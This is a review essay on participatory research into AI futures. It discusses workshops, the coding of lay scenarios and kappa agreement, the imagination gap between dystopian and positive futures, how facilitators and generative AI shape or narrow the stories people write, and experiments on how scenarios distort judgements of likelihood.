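*Three Lessons from Citizen-Centric Participatory AI Design* (Schneiders, Kiden and colleagues, 2026) reports on three workshops held in 2024 and 2025 about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. Eight members of the public took part in the first workshop and six in the second, including students, priests, journalists and retirees. Participants completed a story in which they wake up to find that an agent has done something extraordinary or awful. They then built models of agents from materials such as Lego and Play-Doh and described how each might help or harm the community it was meant for.

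The third workshop had 43 participants from government, industry, AI research and charities. They placed the models on a timeline from 2025 to 2035 according to when they thought such agents could exist, and discussed whether the agents would work and what they would require.

Schneiders and colleagues found it difficult to keep participants meaningfully involved. Each workshop had new participants, which brought in more views, but the people who had built the models weren't there when the specialists assessed them, so they couldn't correct a misunderstanding or learn why an idea was impractical. The researchers now think participants should stay for the whole process. That would make recruitment harder, and people who return several times may come to think like the researchers.

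Participants also didn't necessarily agree on what an "agent" was, or whether a simple set of if-then rules counted as AI, so the team began with a short introduction that included good and bad examples. Schneiders and colleagues admit that this could have steered participants, and that a group of computer scientists isn't neutral about AI. They recommend that researchers stay aware of their own biases, which is good advice, but how much the introduction changed the results remains unknown.

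The third difficulty was turning 14 imaginative models into something developers could use. The specialists could say what was feasible, but an idea can be worth taking seriously for other reasons. Suppose someone builds an agent that sits with lonely neighbours and never reports anything to a company. Specialists might reject it because no company would pay for it, but they would still learn from it that people want companionship without surveillance.

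### How stories become findings

Researchers usually turn stories into data by coding them, which means attaching labels such as "job loss" to passages and grouping the labels into themes. Two researchers separately coded the same 30 of the news stories, compared their labels and agreed on a joint list. One of them then coded the remaining 89, adding labels where necessary, and the whole team discussed the excerpts until everyone agreed. Discussion can improve the labels, but it doesn't show how often two people would have read a story differently.

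Cohen's kappa measures this by comparing how often two coders agree with how often they would agree by chance. Suppose two coders each read 100 stories and decide whether each one describes job loss:

| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 30 | 10 |
| First coder: no | 10 | 50 |

They agree on 80 stories, or 0.80. Each says yes to 40% of the stories, so if they were labelling at random at those rates, they would both say yes to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 of the stories and both say no to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Chance agreement is therefore 0.52, and

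κ = (0.80 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial. Two researchers on Barnett's team reached 0.94 when screening papers for their review, but deciding whether a paper belongs in a review is much easier than deciding what a story is about.

Three researchers on the Particip-AI team developed the labels from 80 people's answers, and GPT-4 applied them to the rest. Agreement between GPT-4 and the researchers, measured by kappa, was 0.51 for the benefits of an application, about 0.66 for its harms, and 0.77 to 0.87 for the simpler question of which groups would be affected. Since GPT-4 coded about three-quarters of the answers, small differences between the reported percentages may not mean much.

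Agreement between coders is particularly hard to assess for rare themes. Suppose two coders each find religion in three of 100 stories, but only one story is on both lists. They still agree on 96 stories, because neither finds religion in 95, yet kappa is only about 0.31. Researchers ask lay people to write scenarios in large part to learn about unusual concerns, so they should report agreement for rare labels separately or have several people read every story that might contain one.

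High agreement also doesn't mean that the coders are right. In Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, three researchers and three language models sorted predicted consequences of AI into risks, benefits and unclear cases. The models scored 0.91 with one another on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that works for more than two coders, while the researchers scored 0.73. Language models learn from much the same text, so they may make the same mistakes.

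Scenario authors are best placed to spot a wrong label, but none of the three surveys let them check how researchers had interpreted their answers. The explanations that chatbot writers gave for their stories help a little. Checking is easier in a workshop, where participants can group their own notes and object when someone misdescribes an idea.

Even an accurately coded story shows only what its author imagined. Kieslich and colleagues suggest that experts or respondents to a larger survey could next judge how plausible, severe and likely the impacts are. Researchers can also treat patterns in the stories as hypotheses to test. In the chatbot study, among people who had experienced discrimination at least sometimes, 39% described desirable impacts, compared with 51% of the others. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, a study would need about 530 people split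 evenly between the two groups, five times the 106 who took part.

Such follow-up tests can give less clear results than the first study. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) asked people to judge AI applications before and after weighing the harms and benefits. The overall change fell just short of statistical significance. Participants became less accepting of an AI lifestyle coach, while for AI medical advice they mainly became more confident in their judgements.

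### Comparison with lists made by experts

Researchers compare the themes in lay people's scenarios with existing lists of AI risks to see whether lay people have added anything. Mun and colleagues used a list that Irene Solaiman and colleagues drew up with experts in 2023. They report that their participants raised additional or more detailed harms, including distrust in AI, distrust in institutions and stalled progress. Experts more often mentioned environmental harm and the treatment of workers who label data for AI systems. The news researchers thought that the stories in their study added the economic pressures and moral dilemmas of media workers.

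How new these themes are depends partly on how broadly researchers read the expert lists. Solaiman's categories "trustworthiness and autonomy" and "labor and creativity" could cover distrust in AI and the fate of journalists. Lay people will rarely add anything if the categories are broad enough, but almost every story will be new if they are very narrow, because no expert list mentions a particular journalist facing a particular deadline. To make the comparison fair, researchers would have to choose the level of detail before reading the stories.

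About 6% of Particip-AI participants (17 people) mentioned distrust in institutions as a possible harm from AI misuse, and a similar number mentioned it as a possible harm from poor AI performance.

What lay people leave out can also be informative. None of the 119 news stories mentioned AI's environmental harms. If 2.5% of such writers would have mentioned them, a sample of 119 had about a 95% chance of including at least one mention. However, the writers were prompted to focus on the news, and might have mentioned electricity use if asked about AI in general. Participants in the Global AI Dialogues did discuss environmental risks, but they had received cards describing risks from the academic literature, so the idea may not have been their own.

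### New ideas or familiar headlines

Lay authors might mostly be repeating what they have seen in the media, and the news study provides some evidence for this. Labour, politics, legal rights, education and social cohesion came up in all three groups, and Kieslich and colleagues note that lost jobs and disinformation were already prominent in public debate. The absence of environmental harms is also consistent with this explanation, since earlier studies had found little public awareness of them.

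Some of the details seem more original. A few respondents suggested allowing only vetted people to use generative AI, an idea the researchers hadn't found in the debate over European AI law. Polish writers connected disinformation with Russia's war against Ukraine. The theme was familiar, but the stories showed where people felt most exposed to it. Stories that repeat widely reported worries can also be useful, because those worries may be well founded and a policymaker may want to know which ones people take seriously.

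A proper test of whether lay people contribute new themes would give the same prompt to equal numbers of lay people and experts, because a larger group will usually produce more ideas. A third group would list what it had heard about AI in the media. Before anyone wrote, the researchers would collect recent news coverage and expert risk lists. Coders who didn't know who had written each story would then count the themes in the lay stories that appeared in neither collection, and other judges would rate how plausible those themes were, since new ideas can be nonsensical. To test community authorship, researchers would need to compare people working together over several sessions with similar people writing alone.

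None of these studies has made that full comparison. Fröhling and colleagues came closest. They had 42 lay people and 42 experts work alone on three AI products: a toy that answers children's questions, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an app for arranging assisted dying. Participants used a futures wheel, a method in which they start with one development and repeatedly ask what would happen next. About four in ten participants could ask an AI system for help. The researchers also ran the exercise, for these products and a companion chatbot, with language models as simulated participants, each assigned an attitude such as "skeptical" or "enthusiastic".

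Without AI help, lay people identified 14 to 20 distinct risks per product and experts identified 7 to 17. For the griefbot, other experts judged 43% of the lay people's risks to be systemic, meaning that they could affect society widely, compared with 12% of the experts' risks. This doesn't support the idea that experts think about society while lay people think only about themselves, though the numbers of risks are small.

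The human participants' risks scored low on novelty. The simulated participants' risks were not very novel either, with average scores between 2.6 and 3.0 out of 5. Separate sets of experts rated the human and simulated risks, although seven specialists later rated both. Raters didn't know where a risk came from, which is a strength, but their novelty scores depended on which risks they had already heard of. Fröhling and colleagues didn't compare the risks with media coverage, so a low score could mean that participants were repeating the news or that they had independently reached an idea experts already knew.

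Part of the missing test would take little work. In the chatbot study, Kieslich and colleagues recorded how much AI news each participant followed, but used this only to predict whether a story would describe desirable or undesirable impacts. They could compare the stories with news coverage from the preceding months and check whether people who followed more AI news wrote stories closer to that coverage.

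## What shapes and limits what participants imagine

Participants get ready-made ideas about AI from films as well as news coverage. Films supply whole plots, which even people who haven't seen the films tend to know. In a workshop, participants also respond to the facilitator's questions, the starting material and sometimes an AI system that drafts the text. Researchers need to account for these influences before they treat a scenario as the participants' own view.

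### The imagination gap

For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 undergraduates in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, about the long-term future of AI and robots. They excluded STEM students and anyone working in IT. They conducted half the interviews between October 2021 and April 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and half between October 2024 and February 2025.

Interviewers asked each student to imagine a negative future and a positive one, regardless of how likely they were. In a separate part of the interview, they asked what the student expected to happen. Someone who describes a robot uprising may be repeating a familiar story, and a researcher who asked only for imagined futures could mistake that story for a prediction.

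More than half of the students said a bad future was easier to talk about than a good one. For bad futures, they described uprisings, machine dictatorships and people with nothing useful left to do, and many named *Terminator*, *The Matrix* or *Black Mirror*. About a third used a film as shorthand and relied on the interviewer to fill in the rest; one answered only "Like the Matrix!" Some students described a good future in detail, but most descriptions of good futures were brief and general, such as better healthcare or robots that wash the dishes, and very few mentioned films. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference the AI futures imagination gap. They think it exists because people have too few positive stories to borrow from, rather than too little hope.

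The students' expectations were much milder than the futures they imagined. Most believed that science fiction exaggerates real problems, while six thought it entirely unrealistic and only two thought it highly realistic. They typically put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away.

Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction without prompting, though only 15 liked it. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of those eight still brought it up. This shows films are a common reference point, but a student might cite *Terminator* to illustrate a worry that came from somewhere else.

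The use of shorthand complicates the claim that bad futures are more vivid. "Like the Matrix!" is a less detailed answer than a description of a voice-controlled house, because the detail is all in the film. Vicsek and Pinter give no measure of how long or detailed the answers were, so readers have to rely on the researchers' judgement. The cause of any difference is also uncertain. One student suggested that bad futures have more potential for drama. If so, good futures may be harder to describe whatever films people have seen, and more hopeful films would help only a little.

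The two kinds of future also differed in scale. Whole societies collapsed in the bad ones, while the good ones looked like the present with better appliances. The American chatbot stories similarly described many benefits for individuals but few for society. Anyone who built a scenario set from this material would be comparing a transformed bad world with a good one that had hardly changed.

Many students in the later interviews had used ChatGPT or similar tools. They relied less on films and talked more about misinformation, lost jobs and unfair automated decisions. The earlier students had often assumed that AI could not be truly creative, but this belief had largely disappeared by 2024. The new tools made science fiction seem more realistic to some students and exaggerated to others. Experience with AI also gave students more material for imagining good futures, but many still found this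 hard.

Vicsek and Pinter interviewed different people each time, so they can't show that anyone's thinking changed. News coverage of AI also changed between the two periods. And with 30 people in each, a difference of up to about 25 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The sample is young, educated and urban, and Vicsek and Pinter suggest that such people may fear AI less than others and may have seen more dystopian films than older people. The British workshop participants found risks easier to grasp than opportunities, which suggests that the gap isn't limited to Hungarian students, but the interviews don't give a reliable estimate of its size.

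### How facilitators steer a group

In May 2026, the research cluster SCRIPTS and a science fiction bookshop held a workshop in Berlin on AI in 2036. According to SCRIPTS's *No miracles, no aliens! How will AI transform liberal societies by 2036?* (2026), 17 people attended. The organisers formed three groups of about five and told one to write a dystopia, one a utopia and one an ambivalent future. A science fiction expert coached each group, and the stories had to be plausible and concrete.

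The dystopian group's story ended at a Berlin Olympics where the crowd watched giant screens, because the city had failed to get the real Games. In the ambivalent story, some children learned with a public AI system while richer parents paid for a better one. The utopian group imagined AI that helped pupils learn and reduced bureaucracy so much that a skate park was built in record time.

*On the Possibility of Imagining Utopias* (Hermann, 2026), written by the utopian group's coach, explains how the group imagined its utopia. Participants in earlier workshops had often produced clichés, such as flying cars, or assumed that well-informed people always make the right decisions. So Hermann's group started with AI applications its members wanted, then imagined a typical day for an invented teenager called Kai. The group also decided it had to fix politics first, by breaking up monopolies and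 introducing a basic income.

Kai's day included the kind of detail that most of the Budapest students' good futures lacked, even though the group had only about an hour to write it. One participant told Hermann that he had never thought so positively about the future before. This is encouraging, but it is one remark, reported by the facilitator. The workshop's participants were also better prepared than the students, as they included a company's head of AI, a retired IT specialist and two people who had written science fiction.

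In the exercise behind SCRIPTS's *Contested Futures* (2026), each kind of future had its own coach and its own group, so nobody can tell which of the three made the stories different. The organisers could have learned more by having every group try all three futures and rotating the coaches. They also fixed the balance of good and bad futures in advance, so it doesn't show whether participants were optimistic or pessimistic. The coaches then wrote the three longer texts in the publication, so readers see what participants imagined less directly.

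The organisers of a larger online workshop, held in December 2020, asked only for positive futures. It was part of a project for the World Economic Forum and a Berkeley research centre on AI safety, and its roughly 90 participants were economists, technologists, academics and science fiction writers rather than lay people. One of its designers describes it in Techdirt's *How We Created A Virtual Workshop*. The designers worried that a fixed happy ending would prevent surprises and that the results would be boring, so they built difficulties into the exercises:

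- Participants listed what AI would make abundant and what would then become scarce, much as abundant information has made attention scarce.
- Each team chose measures of a successful society, and another team looked for ways that pursuing them could go wrong.
- Teams told a story in four headlines: an obstacle, some progress, a setback and a success.
- Partway through, the organisers announced a huge earthquake, and teams worked out how their imagined institutions would cope.

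These exercises allowed for conflict, but participants could not conclude that the good future was unattainable. Teams had to write a fourth headline announcing success even if they thought the obstacle was insurmountable. The workshop could therefore produce ideas for overcoming obstacles but not test whether they would work.

Participants who were asked for good futures still disagreed about what a good future is. *6 positive AI visions for the future of work* (Russell and Susskind, 2021) summarises the whole project, which involved more than 150 experts. Some wanted a basic income to free people from traditional work, while others saw that as an admission of failure. In one of the six visions, society decides against excessive automation. The project is a useful source of material for positive scenarios, but neither it nor the British set of 2023, in which every scenario is troubled, is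 evidence of how well AI will go.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

Vicsek and Pinter recommend backcasting because it makes participants describe a desirable future first. They cite a 2025 study in which AI experts used the method to develop a vision of AI closely connected with well-being, nature and justice. But that study involved experts, and the imagination gap was found among lay people. Lay people in the Global AI Dialogues were able to do backcasting, but this doesn't show that it helped them imagine richer good futures.

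A RAND workshop in June 2024 exposed a difficulty with this remedy. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes how 12 business leaders, technologists, former politicians and policy experts worked backward from a flourishing world in 2045. The participants had no shared idea of what that world would look like and no time to develop one, so the organisers gave them two versions of it. The organisers now recommend beginning with scenarios that participants have written.

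Each of the two groups pretended to have written a bestseller in 2045 about how the good future came about. In the morning, they challenged their scenarios, and one group doubted that AI would make the world economy 20 times larger. Over lunch, they heard how earlier technologies had displaced workers, fed stock market bubbles and created monopolies. The afternoon discussions were broader and covered new kinds of institutions and more flexible regulation. Lempert and colleagues think the history helped, but the morning's practice could also explain the change, and there was no comparison group that skipped the history lesson.

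The evidence for using varied starting material is stronger, because the healthcare experiment with speculative stories included a control group. Organisers should use examples of both success and failure, since one-sided material can steer a discussion.

Working backward from more than one future may also help, because it keeps some of the contrast that a single desirable future lacks. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a July 2026 workshop where 46 leaders from AI companies, unions and other organisations mapped two very different futures and looked for actions worth taking now in either case.

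Asking for good and bad futures separately is the easiest remedy, but it does more to show that participants struggle to imagine good futures than to help them do so. The chatbot writers could choose which kind of effect to describe, so the shortage of stories about benefits to society might reflect their opinions or just how hard such stories are to invent. The Budapest students had to attempt both kinds of future, and many struggled with the good one. Vicsek and Pinter don't say whether they varied the order of the questions. A student who has just described a machine dictatorship may find it hard to change mood, so researchers should ask half the participants about the good future first.

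### Generative AI as a co-author

Participants in scenario workshops often choose the trends, then wait for experts to write the stories. In *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, Persson, Amann and colleagues tried to shorten this process with ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model. They worked on the future of recycling with ten managers of a municipal energy and environmental company in Borås, Sweden.

Two groups of managers each picked one outcome, such as cheap or volatile energy, for each of seven themes. The list allowed 288 combinations. A facilitator turned the choices into prompts, and ChatGPT drafted the scenarios while the managers listened to a presentation. The groups discussed the drafts the same day.

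Rafael Ramírez, who led the 2015 article on scenarios as a scholarly method, now recommends AI for faster work too. *A Faster Way to Build Future Scenarios* (Ramírez, Lang and colleagues, 2026) describes companies that used AI to avoid waiting six months or more for useful insights. Those companies also focused the work on what their planners needed, so AI explains only part of the speedup. Faster drafting doesn't replace the rounds of outside criticism that the 2015 article relied on. Checking drafts also takes time. In *Fabula* (2026), a study of an AI writing tool, one professional found that reviewing the generated versions took longer than writing a scene from scratch.

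The Swedish managers chose the trends, but ChatGPT supplied many of the consequences. In a cheerful example the researchers had prepared, private companies take over waste management and start designing products that are easier to recycle. In "Tough match", which one group created, private companies take over and coordination suffers. Energy prices are volatile in both stories, but only the cheerful one has advanced storage to deal with them. The prompts Persson and colleagues published don't ask for these differences, though facilitators also refined the drafts. A researcher who used the stories to study the managers' views on privatisation might be studying ChatGPT's output instead. The managers did notice some of this. ChatGPT presented as good at least one trend that some of them considered bad, which started a discussion.

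### Whether participants feel that the story is theirs

Six of the ten Swedish managers answered a survey after the workshop. Five of them rated their agreement that creating a scenario had made them feel ownership of it at 4 on a five-point scale, and the sixth rated it at 3. One respondent remembered "almost nothing" about the scenarios. The average score for whether ChatGPT had added value was 4.3, but no group worked without it, so the survey can't show whether it increased or reduced the feeling of ownership. The managers may have felt ownership because they chose the trends and argued about the results.

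People probably feel more ownership when they do more of the work. *AnchoredAI* (2025) cites a study by Joshi and Vogel in which people felt more personally invested in a text when they wrote longer prompts. Some writers in the *Fabula* study considered a text theirs because they had edited it heavily, while others felt that their own voice was missing. This suggests that participants in the Swedish arrangement, where a facilitator wrote the prompts, felt less ownership than they could have.

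AI can also guide the writer instead of producing the draft. *If You Had to Pitch Your Ideal Software* (2025) tested an assistant for writing "user scenarios", which describe how someone would use a program. The assistant suggested next steps but left the concrete details to the participants, who included lay people, and the resulting scenarios were well structured and detailed. A short account of using software is much easier to write than a story about society in 2045, but the same approach could suit both.

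### Whether AI narrows the range of stories

An AI system can also steer a group by showing some ideas and leaving out others. *Negotiating Future Visions with AI-Generated Images in Cooperative Design Workshops* (Kubota, Maruya and colleagues, 2026) describes how 31 visitors to a Japanese science museum imagined future cities with digital signs. The visitors discussed their ideas in eight groups, facilitators turned the ideas into prompts for an image generator, and the groups discussed each new image.

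In one group, several people suggested using the signs in disasters, for example to help find missing people in a park. The facilitator put these ideas in the prompt, but the image mainly showed roads, and the group went on to talk about traffic without deciding to drop the disaster ideas. One participant asked, "Is the park somewhere else?" and said nothing more on the recording. Across the groups, participants developed the look and layout of their cities more than the purpose of the technology or who would maintain it.

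The images also sometimes broadened the discussion. Another group had proposed screens on bridges, roads and guardrails. When its members saw them all in one picture, they found the city exhausting and began to talk about greenery and sunlight. Kubota and colleagues did not study any groups working without AI images. The first author already suspected that the images narrowed discussion, though the team looked for cases that contradicted this. The team suggests that groups pause between images to ask which concerns are missing.

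Text has a similar problem. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) gave language models writing prompts that people had already answered on Reddit. The models' stories resembled one another much more than the human stories did, especially when they came from the same model. This held across model families and sizes, so a more capable model may not solve the problem. *Investigating the Perception of the Future in GPT-3, -3.5 and GPT-4* (2026) compared scenarios from older models with human ones. Experts couldn't tell them apart, but GPT-4 had the least varied vocabulary, and the models' scenarios hardly differed between 2030, 2040 and 2050.

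People who use AI for help can have more ideas individually but fewer as a group. Suppose ten people each list four risks, one shared by everyone and three unique. Together they have 1 + (10 × 3) = 31 different risks. With a chatbot's help, each lists six, but five are shared and only one is unique, so the group has 5 + (10 × 1) = 15. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment with this pattern, in which ChatGPT users each produced more ideas while the group's ideas became more alike. *Echoes in AI* (2025) cites a similar finding. This is a serious drawback for studies that use lay participants to find unusual concerns. It could also mislead anyone comparing workshops, because ten towns that use the same chatbot may seem to have reached the same ideas independently.

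How people use AI also affects what they imagine. Zoccarato, Toletti and Lettieri (2025), in *Envisioning the Future Using Generative AI*, found that innovation managers used ChatGPT to do the whole task, to confirm what they already believed, or to look up information that supported their own thinking. A manager who uses it for confirmation will probably get a fluent scenario that doesn't challenge those beliefs.

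Some developers are trying to make AI increase variety. *Polyscene* (2026) automates scenario planning with the explicit goal of making the scenarios differ from one another. Fröhling and colleagues gave their simulated participants contrasting attitudes, which served a similar purpose but added little novelty. As a simpler precaution, workshop organisers can collect a written list of participants' own ideas before showing them any AI output, then check every draft against it.

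## What imagining a scenario does to judgements of likelihood

Scenario writers add causes, characters and dates to help readers picture a future and take it seriously. Each added detail makes the future less probable, because it could turn out to be wrong. In experiments since the 1970s, people have often judged the more detailed version more likely anyway. Other experiments suggest that scenarios make people more flexible and less sure of their forecasts. In research on AI futures, organisers often ask participants what they expect just after showing them a story, so both effects could influence the answers.

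### Why detail lowers the odds

Suppose a scenario about programmers has five steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Chance that the story has held up so far |
|---|---|
| AI does most of the work of junior programmers | 80% |
| Software firms stop hiring graduates | 64% |
| Half as many students choose computer science | 51% |
| Universities close departments | 41% |
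| The country runs short of senior engineers | 33% |

If a scenario has five steps, and each has a 0.8 probability given the earlier ones, the probability of the whole scenario is 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33. A reader who checks the steps one at a time will find each one likely and may conclude that the whole scenario is too, although it will fail about two times in three.

This follows from the conjunction rule, under which two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(B). Judging the combination to be more likely than one of its parts is called the conjunction fallacy.

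The 33% is the probability of this story, not of the shortage. The country could also run short of senior engineers because they emigrate. If a shortage has a 20% chance of happening when the chain breaks, its total probability is 0.33 + (0.67 × 0.20) ≈ 0.46. A minister who dismisses the shortage because the story seems far-fetched would also be mistaken.

### The conjunction experiments

The best-known test of the rule is about a woman called Linda. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described her as outspoken, bright and concerned with social justice. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second answer, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

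Some students may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who wasn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman therefore tried the wording "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", and 57% of a new group still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error on a rating scale. Expertise in the subject itself did little to prevent it. When practising physicians ranked a patient's possible symptoms, they made the same error in 91% of cases on average.

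A plausible cause can affect judgements of likelihood in the same way as a fitting description. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how likely an outcome was, and asked another group about the same outcome with a cause attached. They put a question about a flood to 245 undergraduates, and two other questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982. Most of the people at the congress were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work.

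| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Average estimate, outcome alone | Average estimate, outcome with cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | An earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | The Soviet Union invades Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.22% | 0.36% |

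Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. Those who read about Poland may have learned of a route to a diplomatic break that the others hadn't considered. If so, the others' low estimate could be the mistaken one, caused by a lack of imagination rather than bad logic. This explanation doesn't work for Linda, because those students saw both statements. But the Poland case suggests that a scenario can sometimes correct a judgement by supplying a missing possibility.

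Adding a motive can also make an act seem more likely. Students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. When the finding was that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police", 50% did. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive has this effect when it explains the act well, seems fairly likely in itself and isn't obvious.

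Scenario writers look for this kind of cause. The European participants who wrote about AI and the news, for example, had to give their characters motives and connect events in a plot. The motives and plots helped researchers understand how harm might come about, but they could also make the harm seem more likely to readers.

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help set limits on its probability. But they objected to using scenarios as the main way of estimating probabilities. People who do this tend to overestimate the chance of an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, and underestimate the chance of one that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as a plan failing.

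### Imagining an event makes it seem likelier

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely, even without a detailed story. In *The effect of imagining an event on expectations for the event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine the result of the 1976 American presidential election before it took place. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Gerald Ford winning did. Earlier researchers had asked people to explain a hypothetical event, and thought that explaining it made it seem more likely by creating causal connections. Carroll offered a simpler explanation, the availability heuristic, by which people judge an event more likely when it comes to mind easily.

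*Self-relevant scenarios as mediators of likelihood estimates and compliance* (Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter, 1982) reports that people who imagined themselves winning a contest or being arrested then believed more strongly that the event could happen to them. In another of the experiments, homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe than those who had only heard about its benefits. Because imagining also changed behaviour, the effect can't be limited to how people fill in a rating scale.

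These were simple, familiar events. The effect may be different for AI takeover or mass unemployment, which people may find easy to picture but still dismiss as fiction. The Hungarian students who described robot uprisings typically put the worst outcomes a century or more away. Still, if imagining something does make it seem more likely, the imagination gap would tend to inflate the perceived likelihood of bad AI futures more than that of good ones.

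### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which reports a long-running study of how well experts forecast, includes scenario exercises on the futures of Canada and Japan. Political experts judged how likely various outcomes were, including Quebec leaving Canada. They then worked through more specific scenarios leading to those outcomes and judged the probabilities again.

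If a list of outcomes covers every possibility without overlap, their probabilities have to add up to one. After the scenario exercises, the experts' totals rose well above one. Each story had made its own outcome seem more likely, and the experts hadn't lowered the probabilities of the others enough to compensate.

The same thing could easily happen with the OECD's four scenarios of AI progress. Suppose a reader finds each convincing in turn and gives them probabilities of 30%, 40%, 45% and 35%, which add up to 150%. Each figure looks reasonable by itself, so an organiser who asked about only one scenario would not notice the problem.

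The experts most affected were those Tetlock calls foxes, who draw on many ideas and are comfortable with exceptions. Hedgehogs, who explain events through one big idea, changed their estimates less. This is surprising, since foxes were the better forecasters in the rest of the study, partly because they responded more to evidence. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that when events surprised them, foxes moved their beliefs about 59% as far as probability theory required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. The same openness seems to have made foxes give too much weight to stories that contained no new evidence.

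Tetlock also compared forecasts with what happened, which none of the earlier experiments did. Quebec stayed in Canada, so experts who had raised their probability of secession did worse on that question. But the 1995 referendum was decided by about one percentage point, and a single outcome can't show that a high probability was unreasonable.

Forecasters can learn to check that the probabilities of all the options add up to 100%. In the Good Judgment Project, a later forecasting programme that Tetlock helped to lead, some forecasters received training in scenario development. According to Collins, in *Better forecasting*, the training included this check, along with exploring assumptions and considering best and worst cases.

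### Experiments that found benefits

Advocates of scenario planning often say it reduces overconfidence. Paul Schoemaker tested this in *Multiple scenario development* (1993). MBA students chose a strategic issue they knew about and forecast figures such as a firm's profit margin or market share, with a range around each forecast. After using scenarios, they gave wider ranges.

For instance, a student who had put next year's market share between 18% and 22% might have widened this to between 15% and 25%. That would be an improvement if the first range was too narrow, as people's ranges often are. Finding out would require checking how often the true figures fell inside the original and revised ranges. The experiment also had no control group, so some students might have widened their ranges only because they had thought about the question for longer.

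Schoemaker knew about the conjunction fallacy and argued that scenarios make use of it. In his view, a detailed story makes a neglected possibility seem more likely than it should, and this offsets planners' overconfidence in the future they expect. However, the two errors may not be the same size.

Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, got a different result. They asked psychology undergraduates to forecast things such as world population and Chicago's murder rate five decades ahead. Students who had read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group. They probably knew less about these topics than Schoemaker's students knew about the issues they had chosen, so the scenarios may have given them a feeling of knowledge they had lacked.

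Reading contrasting scenarios doesn't reliably stop an imagined scenario from seeming more likely. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people made a forecast based on one scenario, and some also saw an opposing one. Those who saw both made more extreme forecasts in the direction of the first scenario and were more confident in them, apparently because a good future looks even better next to a bad one. In a separate experiment on production planning, people given best-case and worst-case scenarios made less accurate forecasts because they focused on whichever scenario matched the latest figure.

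Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, studied the framing bias, in which people choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. A manager might approve an AI system that "keeps 200 of 600 jobs" but reject one that "cuts 400 of 600 jobs". In an experiment with 252 graduate management students, scenario planning reduced this bias. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did, but the students rated their own decisions, and people may think well of decisions they have just made with an absorbing method. The framing result is more convincing because the researchers could observe the choices directly.

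A decision can also improve when people pay more attention to how it could go wrong. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, using a computer tool that presented the uncertainty as either scenarios or forecasts. Participants who saw scenarios more often chose strategies that worked across a wide range of futures, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

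### What happened to professionals' judgements

Students in an experiment don't have to live with their decisions, so Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues ran the workshops for *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014) at three American transport organisations. Each was choosing real investments, such as highways, rail lines and ports. The participants, who included executives, government planners and consultants, knew that the host organisation would consider their advice.

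A few days before each workshop, the experts said whether the organisation should make each investment and how sure they were. Each expert was then randomly assigned one of three or four scenarios, with types of organisation spread evenly across the scenarios. In the morning, people with the same scenario discussed it and divided 100 points among the investments according to how useful they would be in that future. They could also veto investments that would be wasteful. Then they answered the original questions again. After lunch, everyone saw all the scenarios, compared the groups' evaluations and answered a third time.

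The full set of scenarios didn't change overall confidence. Experts assessing 15 investments at an ocean port had an average confidence of 81% both before and after the scenarios, even though about 70% of their individual judgements changed. At a state transport department, 46% of judgements were "highly certain" both before and after the workshop.

The experts did become more willing to keep their options open. Twenty-seven of them at a federal agency chose among four investment strategies for each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. The share of answers favouring the least flexible strategy, which committed the agency to specific projects, fell from 65% to 50%, while the share favouring the two most flexible strategies rose from 20% to 34%.

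The effect is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The study had no control group, and a day of discussion with other experts might have made people more flexible even without scenarios. The statistical test also treated the 351 answers as independent, although they came from only 27 people, so it overstated the certainty of the result.

The morning results are more troubling. At the port, experts changed 71% of their judgements after working with a single scenario. When an investment proved useful in an expert's scenario, 63% of the changed judgements became more favourable to it, compared with 47% of all changed judgements. When it proved wasteful, 69% became less favourable, compared with 53% overall. Experts who had been certain beforehand changed only 37% of their judgements.

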